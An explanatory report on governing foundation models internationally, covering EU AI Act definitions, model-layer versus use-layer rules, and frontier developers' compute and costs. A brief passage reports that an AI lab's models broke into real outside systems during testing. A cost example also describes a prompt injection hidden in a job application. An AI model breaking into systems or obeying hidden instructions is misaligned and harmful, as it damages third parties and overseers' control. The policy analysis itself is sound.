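# Governing foundation models internationally: why many put them first, and how this differs from regulating narrow AI

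## What is a foundation model, and how does it differ from a narrow AI system?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that one organisation trains on very broad data and many others put to different uses. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A narrow AI system does one defined job, such as reading X-rays or flagging suspicious card payments. According to *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, an explainer from the Austrian regulator RTR, EU legislators began with systems for a more or less specific purpose, such as autonomous driving, and turned to general models after ChatGPT reached the public.

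Many people who work on AI policy now want international rules to start with foundation models and the few companies that train the most capable ones. Others would regulate particular uses, leave regulation to individual states, or prioritize wider access to the technology. The debate relies on a few terms from computer science and EU law, and the two sets of terms do not correspond exactly.

### How a foundation model reaches the market

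Developers and data workers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and try to filter out harmful content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the next step, pre-training, sets them. A training program gives the model an example with a piece missing, the model predicts the piece, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of BERT, an early Google language model that learned by guessing the missing word in sentences like "I like ___ sprouts". Because the hidden word is itself the answer, nobody has to label the data by hand. This method, called self-supervised learning,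 lets developers train on billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training is expensive, and a run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Training produces a base model that can do things nobody set as training tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could take on a new task from a plain-language description. Bommasani and colleagues point out that its developers had neither trained it specifically for this nor expected it.

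The developer then shapes the base model's behaviour in post-training. It may train the model further on specific material, such as radiological images. It may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers alternate between applying these techniques and testing the model until it performs as they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from model size.

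A model becomes a product when someone builds software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. A model's developer can sell access to it over the internet, usually through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and they raise policy problems of their own.

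Other firms then adapt the model. Some write instructions for it and build a customer-service assistant on top. Others fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. Most of the money has already been spent by then, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

All this reworking makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards counts as work on the same model. Different rules apply when another company modifies it.

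### Two ways to rank job applications

A software company that wants to sell employers a tool for ranking job applications could collect several thousand past applications, mark which candidates were hired, and train a classifier on them. The classifier takes in an application and outputs a score. It cannot take in a request for computer code. Before training, its maker knows what the tool is for and who will use it, and can guess what might go wrong. For instance, the classifier may learn to score women lower because past recruiters did.

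The company could instead pay for access to a general model and tell it, in ordinary English, to rank the applications. The same model also writes code for a bank and helps a student with a chemistry problem, and it might receive a chemistry question from someone who intends harm. The organisation that trained the model may never learn that the ranking tool exists.

A job applicant could not tell the two tools apart, but a flaw in the classifier affects only its customers, while a flaw in the general model passes into every product built on it. Bommasani and colleagues call this reliance on a few shared models homogenization. They also saw an advantage in it, since one repair to the shared model can benefit every product downstream. But they conceded that it is harder to reason about a model that strangers may adapt to purposes no one has thought of than about the effects of a specific system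 on specific users, and this has remained a difficulty for the subject since.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats a general model as general-purpose even after someone fine-tunes it for a single prediction task. That seems right, at least as a starting point, because training a model to rank applications does not by itself remove what it learned about chemistry.

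Policy writers therefore distinguish rules at the application layer from rules at the model layer. Application-layer rules govern products and their uses, so they apply to the ranking tool however the company built it. Model-layer rules govern the general model and the organisation that trained it. The distinction hardly matters for the classifier, because the model has only one application and a rule on the product covers nearly everything there is to regulate.

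The developer trains the foundation model. The deployer uses the model, or a product built on it, for a particular purpose; here, the deployer is the employer who screens candidates. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls the software company that builds the ranking tool on the model an integrator. There may also be a separate fine-tuner. One large technology company can fill all these roles. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, somewhat confusingly uses "provider" both for the developer of a model and for the firm that puts a finished system on the market, so the company that trained the model and the maker of the ranking tool are both providers.

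Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Multiplying two numbers and adding a third makes two FLOP. The total is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples:

training compute ∝ parameters × training examples

Doubling either one roughly doubles the compute. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. RTR estimates that a smartphone would have to run continuously for 100,000 years to reach 10²⁵. Regulators like using compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and several laws use a compute threshold to decide which models carry extra duties. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

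States that want to act together at either layer can choose among several kinds of instrument. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A political declaration, such as the one from Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023, records shared intentions but has no legal force. A technical standard specifies in detail how to test or document a system, and a voluntary commitment is a promise made by a company. For example, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the safeguards that seven AI companies agreed with the White House in July 2023.

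### The Stanford term and the European one

Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021. They defined it as any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks". *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidate names, including "platform model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". "Large language model" was too narrow because the group also had in mind models of images, speech and proteins. They chose "foundation" because a foundation comes first and is useless until somebody builds on it. They avoided "foundational" because it would have suggested that these models supply the basic principles of AI.

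The Stanford group also considered the term "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it did not convey that these models are unfinished. European legislators chose it anyway. The Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications (point 63 of the definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page). It lists training on a large amount of data with self-supervision as a typical feature. The definition applies however the developer puts the model on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this wording.

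The two definitions cover much the same models, but the Stanford one emphasizes what others can build from a model, while the European one emphasizes how much the model can already do. The European definition gives no measure of "significant generality", so the Commission's Guidelines supply a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It must also be versatile, so a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

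A "frontier model" is a foundation model that is among the most capable at the time, so a model can lose the label as newer ones overtake it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of places that train no frontier models but have some influence over how others use and govern them, treats frontier AI as the most capable part of a larger class. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 similarly defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The general model in the example above could be a frontier model, but the classifier could not, even if it ranked applications better than any other system, because it is not a foundation model.

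"Generative AI" refers to systems that produce content such as text, images, music or video. It only partly overlaps with general-purpose models, although RTR presents it as a sub-area of them. One of the Commission's own examples is a model that can only compose music from text prompts, which is generative but, in the Commission's view, too narrow to count as general-purpose. Conversely, foundation models can do work that isn't generative. Google used BERT, one of the original foundation models, as a signal in its search engine, which involved no writing. In practice, the terms are used more loosely. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guidance document, groups frontier and generative models under a single umbrella term and contrasts them with "fixed-purpose" systems.

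### A protein model that fits neither description

Some models are hard to classify as either foundation models or narrow AI. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape, and biological function. A user supplies the parts they know and the model fills in the rest, much as BERT fills in a missing word. A biologist can use it to predict a protein's structure, work out what it does, or design a new one. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the two larger ones are available only through the company's interface, which has safety filters. ESM3 can do more than the job-application classifier, but it cannot write code or a cover letter.

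Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examined whether the AI Act applies to ESM3. The model clearly meets one part of the definition, because other software can build on it. Whether it is general enough is harder to determine, because the Act doesn't specify whether versatility within one science is sufficient. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, support different answers. One would treat a model with a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general, which favours including ESM3. The next lists text, audio, images and video as typical outputs, which suggests that legislators had other kinds of model in mind. The Commission's test also requires language, apparently human language, and ESM3 produces none. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the model falls into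 a blind spot.

They think this matters because ESM3 might make some steps towards a biological weapon easier. They base this on their reading of the model's documentation, not on experiments, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much such tools add to the danger. Their legal point does not depend on this judgement. The Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk (its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models) apply only to models that count as general-purpose, yet its criteria for identifying these riskier models mention biological sequences by name.

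The Act might still cover ESM3. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, and they allow a model that fails the language test to qualify if it "exceptionally" shows significant generality. A Commission official could use this exception to argue that the Act covers ESM3, but it is unclear whether the EU's Court of Justice would agree.

Outside EU law, the answer is different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two models comparable to ESM3, AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind. Bommasani and Liang already had protein models in mind in 2021. There is therefore little doubt that ESM3 is a foundation model, but it is probably not a GPAI model under the Commission's current reading of EU law.

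The Commission's language test may also become less useful over time. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of the field, describes AI assistants that run on large language models, take requests in plain English and increasingly call biological foundation models as tools. A user can then design a protein through ordinary conversation, but the test would probably cover only the language model and not the model that designs the protein.

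## Why do rules written for narrow AI fit foundation models badly?

The EU added its separate rules for general-purpose models late. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated AI mainly by its intended use, much as the EU already regulates toys and medical devices. That method works quite well for narrow systems, but it is hard to apply to a model that has no particular use when its developer finishes it.

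### How product law classifies a product

EU product-safety law starts from the maker's statement of what a product is for, which lawyers call its intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. Geotextiles sold for roads must meet a different European standard from those sold for dams. Purpose can also decide whether a sale is valid. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because it was too tall to enter the competitions the buyer wanted it for.

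The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the first draft of the Act, applied the same method to AI. A system's risk class depended on the intended purpose its provider stated in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and listed others as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and examining asylum applications. Some systems, such as chatbots, only had to meet transparency rules, and the rest had no new duties. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024).

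Providers of high-risk systems had to test them, keep records and reach a level of accuracy that suited each system's purpose. Tests did not need to go further than that purpose required.

This works for the job-application classifier. Its maker declares that it screens candidates and, because recruitment is on the list, has to check for problems such as bias against women before selling it. The check is fairly simple to design. The maker can keep some past applications out of the training data, run the finished classifier on them and compare its scores with the known outcomes. Someone else with the same data should get the same result.

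Companies that supplied ready-trained models to other firms had almost no part in this scheme. The draft said only that they "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the providers and users of finished systems. Kutterer explains that the Commission had mostly narrow models in mind and assumed system makers would get whatever information they needed.

### GPT-3 and the 2021 draft

GPT-3 had come out in June 2020, ten months before the proposal, and OpenAI had not built it for any one purpose. Legislators could treat such a model as having no intended purpose, in which case no duties apply. Or they could treat it as intended for every use on the list, in which case the developer must meet the requirements for recruitment, asylum and exam marking, even though it may have no customers in those areas.

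An early proposal in the Council, where national governments negotiate, would have exempted general models. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, drafted a partial compromise for the other governments to discuss. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) provided that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", and that selling or using one would trigger none of the Act's requirements. France, the next chair, proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to general systems in high-risk situations. Under the Czech presidency, governments agreed on a version of this in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, and postponed the details. A developer could still have avoided the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

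In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on foundation models themselves, including design and testing requirements. The political agreement of December 2023 created a separate regime, with documentation duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for those with systemic risk.

American legislators have made similar mistakes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* describes a New Mexico bill that defined AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, and required disclosure of the "sources or owners of the datasets". The maker of the classifier could comply quickly, but a developer that trained its model on much of the internet could hardly comply.

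Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, identify two assumptions that ChatGPT undermined: that every AI system has a specific purpose, and that the firm selling the system also makes the model inside it. They think the EU could still have kept its original design instead of writing separate rules for models. The seller of the finished system could have remained responsible, and a system with several uses could have fallen into several risk classes. Lawmakers wrote separate rules for three reasons. Model developers and system makers were already blaming each other for possible failures, some risks seemed to come from the model whatever anyone used it for, and a model with many uses might have faced conflicting rules. The case for separate rules therefore depends on who can prevent which harms.

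### Four arguments for rules on the model

One argument is that a foundation model acquires dangerous capabilities in training, and every product built on the model inherits them. If a model has learned enough chemistry to help someone make a nerve agent, then a ranking tool, a bank's coding assistant and a student's AI tutor built on it all contain that knowledge, even though the companies selling them didn't put it there.

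This is only partly right, because other firms can change what a model does. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a developer may train its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and another firm may then override that training. A firm can also make a model more dangerous by accident, when it improves a useful ability that also helps with something harmful. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat a customised model's output as the joint product of the developer and the firm that customised it. So the original training does not fix a model's capabilities permanently, but it does supply most of them, and the developer has the first opportunity to test for them. Williams and colleagues still consider developers a sensible place to start, since developers generally have the resources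 to take effective measures.

Another argument is that a single flaw spreads to every deployer. Suppose 10,000 products run on one model, and the model obeys instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A job applicant could write "rank this candidate first" in white letters on a white page, and similar tricks might work on products that summarise contracts or sort email. Say the developer can retrain and test the model for €2 million, after which each product maker spends €500 checking that its product still works. Alternatively, each maker could build its own filter for €20,000. The totals are:

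repair by the developer: €2,000,000 + (10,000 × €500) = €7 million

repair by the product makers: 10,000 × €20,000 = €200 million

The second method is also less reliable. If one maker in ten never builds the filter, 1,000 products keep the fault.

These figures assume that the fault matters in every product. If it matters in only some, only the makers of those products need a filter, but all 10,000 makers still have to check their products after an update to the model.

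| Products in which the fault matters | Developer repairs the model | Affected makers build filters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €7 million | €200 million |
| 350 | €7 million | €7 million |
| 40 | €7 million | €0.8 million |

At these costs, repairing the model is cheaper than repairing each product only if the fault matters in more than 350 products. If a fault affects only 40 recruitment tools, it is better left to their makers. A developer with thousands of paying customers also has its own reasons to fix a widespread fault, so these costs are better evidence about who should make the repair than about whether a law should require it. A company running its own downloaded copy of the model doesn't benefit from the repair until it installs the new version.

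A company that rents a model through an API can send it text and read the replies, but cannot look inside it. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) explains that such a company cannot remove parts of the model and has limited ways to alter it. Extensive routine testing is also expensive, because developers charge by the amount of data. Under the 2021 draft, the maker of the ranking tool would have been responsible for the accuracy of a product whose main component it could not examine.

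Engler would require developers to hand over the model, together with documents about its data and training, to any firm that wants to use it for a high-risk purpose. He does not conclude that lawmakers should regulate the model itself. Firms lack access because developers have made a commercial decision not to give it. Access would allow much better testing, but a small software company still could not afford to repeat the training run. Williams and colleagues add that firms that modify models may know too little about them to recognise the risks, and that developers cannot predict every modification.

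Finally, some harms involve no regulated application. The draft's list of high-risk uses included recruiting staff and marking exams, but it did not cover someone asking a general chatbot for help with a pathogen. The draft also did little to govern models before release. Its rules applied to placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, and the Slovenian text expressly excluded systems used only for research and development. Yet models can do damage during testing. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, had already criticised many policy proposals for ignoring the realities of "safely creating powerful AI", a stage that comes well before sale.

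This last argument is the hardest to answer with a law based purely on products, because there is no product maker to put under a duty. But even if the argument is right, developers may not be able to prevent misuse, and many people who favor regulating uses think developers mostly cannot.

### One hiring tool, two employers

A rule that applies only to the model cannot settle whether a hiring tool discriminates at a particular firm. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking tool, built on the same model, and each receives applications from 100 men and 100 equally qualified women. The first asks the tool to rank candidates by relevant skills and shortlists 21 men and 20 women. The second also tells it to favour unbroken employment. More of the women have taken time off to care for children, so this employer shortlists 28 men and 13 women. The model's developer has seen neither the instruction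 nor the applicants, and could not have found the problem by testing the model more thoroughly.

Problems may also come from a firm's records. Hacker and Holweg describe a chatbot that uses an insurer's past data to assess eligibility for car insurance. If the insurer treated some groups unfairly in the past, the chatbot may do the same, even if the underlying model performed well in general tests.

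General tests are a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. A classifier has one task, so its maker knows what to measure. Evaluators of a foundation model have to test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that do not much resemble the work people give it. Small changes in instructions, or further training, can also alter the results. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* concludes that rules aimed at the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a model's impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, and names employment, housing and health as high-stakes areas.

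Even a narrow system can pass its maker's tests and fail in use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in validation but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

### The case for regulating uses

In Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), written while the Council was still negotiating, Engler defended the Commission's original approach, which exempted a model until someone put it to a covered use such as hiring. He feared that duties on models would expose people who publish them freely to legal liability, and so leave model development to large companies. One of his examples was Bloom, a language model that more than 900 researchers built together. He thought the law should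 not require them to monitor what strangers did with it, since they had no realistic way to do so.

Three months later Engler added that model-level duties would not achieve their aim. Companies might use one language model to search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays and detect abusive posts. Good design cannot guarantee that the model will be accurate and fair in all of these uses, or settle whether anyone should build the essay grader at all. The same duties would apply to a model that only recommends clothes. Engler argued that if the company deploying a model has its own copy, the law can make that one company responsible for the outcome.

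He acknowledged that this does nothing about what he called proliferation harms, such as harassment and fake pornography made with widely available models, and would probably make them slightly worse. But he thought that no rule on the model could prevent them either, and that governments should use measures such as content moderation on online platforms.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, explain why a developer might be unable to prevent misuse. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, but its text is usually ordinary, such as a request to click before a deadline. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which isn't in the model's input. A model could refuse to write such emails only by also refusing legitimate ones, such as marketing. They would therefore put most defences where the attack arrives, in email scanners and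 lists of malicious sites. They apply the same reasoning to biology, since most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology and the hardest steps take place in a laboratory.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. The biological example also depends on how much a model adds to what a person could find without it, and they were writing about the models of early 2024.

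Rules that target a particular technology can also push companies towards a different one. EU law on genetically modified crops applied to one technique, recombinant DNA. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, seed producers turned instead to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that might be at least as risky. A law that regulates outcomes leaves less room for this. Liability law also rarely holds the maker of a general tool responsible for what others do with it. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

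Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) present the most recent version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They rate AI's potential more highly than in earlier versions, regarding advanced AI as transformative and expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely on keeping models out of the wrong hands or on alignment, which means making a model behave as intended. They see both as part of a larger set of defences. The most neglected of these, in their view, is resilience, the ability of institutions and society to withstand harm, which they say "must become central".

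### Rules at both layers

Two months after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, and that sweeping statements in either direction do not help. The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted anyone who hosts a model to have a duty to monitor and report misuse. A host can look at hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal far more than a single email does. The host of a model behind an API is often its developer, so this duty would often fall on developers.

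Resilience also depends on information from developers. A bank cannot prepare for a new kind of attack if it does not know that models can carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that independent testers look for such abilities and give early warning of them, for example if a model could automate a cyberattack from gathering information to hiding the traces. Testers need access to the model for this, preferably before release, and the obvious way to secure it is to require developers to provide it. Early warning matters more if, as Kapoor and colleagues believe, organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities improve.

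*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* favours regulating uses, but accepts rules based on a model's technical properties if three conditions are met: rules on uses are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Help with making a biological weapon could meet these conditions, since punishment after a catastrophe is little use, but bias in a hiring tool would not. The paper also rejects any general exemption for developers, who are few and keep control over the systems they release.

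Williams and colleagues propose a similar division. They would require developers to take some steps to limit dangerous modifications, and would regulate the people and firms that modify models only where those modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. There are a great many modifiers, ranging from individuals to large corporations, so a single set of duties would suit few of them.

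Separate rules for models and for the systems built on them need a clear boundary, which is hard to draw. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that an unclear boundary puts duties on the wrong company, duplicates work and leaves gaps in enforcement. It proposes limiting "model" to the trained parameters and their architecture. Developers do not always use the word this way. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, a document describing the model, also covers safety filters that belong to the product. Model cards have little legal force. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes combining them with usage policies and enforceable licences, so that a firm that adopts a model also takes on obligations.

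Hacker and Holweg suggest that the developer test the base model under general conditions and publish the results, and that the firm adapting it test the adapted version in the setting where it will operate. If something goes wrong, investigators can run the same case on both. In the hiring example, they would give the second employer's 200 applications to the original model without the instruction about unbroken employment. If men and women then did equally well, the instruction would be the likely cause. If women still did worse, the developer would have to explain why. This comparison is possible only if someone has kept the original version of the model.

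## Who trains the most capable models?

About a dozen companies, nearly all in the United States or China, train models at or near the frontier. The exact number depends on how close to the frontier a model must be to count. Most published figures are outsiders' estimates, because developers disclose less than they used to.

Five American-owned developers had the most computing capacity at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models. This list comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

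China's developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. They have much less computing capacity than US developers, but their models are close behind. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Developers in both countries have released stronger models since.

The geography is similar in a wider count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch's data to list 95 "notable" models from 2025. American institutions helped produce 50 of them, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean institutions five, while Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Companies alone produced 87, and universities alone produced one. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", since Epoch also includes models that are historically significant or that researchers cite often.

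### Counting by training compute

In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and found 33. They came from twelve developers, seven of them American and three Chinese. The other two were Mistral in France and Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also met the threshold.

Most of these numbers are estimates. Inflection, an American company, had published the compute figure for one of its models. Epoch calculated others from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. For many, it had to estimate compute from test scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

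The list was far shorter at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold California uses to define a frontier model. According to Epoch AI, the first model above that threshold was Grok-3, from February 2025, and the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size of their leading models or how long they trained them, so any of them may have used more compute.

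### What a frontier model costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the price of a training run from the number of chip-hours it needs:

cost = training compute ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which can in theory do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Suppose the chips achieve a quarter of that speed and rent for $2 an hour:

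10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 112 million chip-hours

112 million × $2 ≈ $225 million

Doing this in 100 days would take about 47,000 chips. Denain and Wu estimate that it would cost between $120 million and $560 million, depending on the speed the chips achieve in pre-training (15% to 35% of their peak) and their hourly price ($1.50 to $3 per chip).

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts these costs using Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI found that costs were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and forecast runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027.

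But a company that could pay for one such run still could not expect to produce a frontier model. Developers first spend heavily on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went on the final runs of released models. They found that the share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. So the price of a final run, the figure people usually quote, understates the cost of entry several times over.

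Developers' total spending on compute is even higher, because they also need computers to serve their users. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

### Chips, electricity and people

Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. These are its estimates for December 2025:

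| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI laboratory and other uses.

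The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million for the whole world. Most AI computing therefore happens outside the five, as Epoch AI also concluded.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Five American companies (those three, Meta and Oracle) hold an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

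The chips need buildings and electricity. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is one in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing in November 2026. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion before it opens. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), although some of that pays for leases and maintenance.

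Few governments spend on AI at anything like the scale of private investors. Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

Expertise is harder to measure. In 2024 Epoch estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have more per person, and Chinese researchers contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. Talent is more widespread than chips, but experience with very large training runs is probably scarce, and it is hard to get without the hardware.

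### The next tier, and everyone else

Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train and sell general models. As of 30 July 2026, both companies were below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations on estimated training compute, so *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* treats France and Canada as having no frontier developer. Epoch estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's compute. LG AI Research in South Korea, also outside the two leading countries, released four notable models in 2025.

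Much smaller models can also be useful. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, trained Olmo 3.1 Think with 32 billion parameters; Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many. Stanford HAI describes the two as comparable on several tests. This seems generous, since its own chart for one of those tests, a school mathematics competition, shows Olmo 3 at 78% and Grok 4 at 93%. But an organisation that does not need the very best model can choose from far more models than those made by frontier developers.

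Many people and firms below this tier adapt existing models or train small ones. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, hosts 5.6 million AI projects, and uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have tripled since 2023. These figures give some idea of the scale, though not all of the projects and uploads are serious products.

Narrow AI belongs almost entirely to this last group. Firms in most countries can find the data and skills to build a system like the job-application classifier. Carbon emissions from training give a rough sense of the difference in scale. Training AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, produced an estimated 0.01 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, while training Grok 4 produced about 72,816 tons.

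### A short list, mostly in two countries

Because there are few frontier developers, a regulator could quickly contact all of them. An agency that wanted to inspect every hiring tool would first have to find the companies that make them.

Most governments have no direct authority over the companies on the list. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. The survey of middle powers describes such a country as governing models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". If the United States and China choose not to regulate, or regulate only for their own security, other countries have to accept the result.

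Even the host states depend on the companies for information. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them. Stanford HAI points out that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check safety claims.

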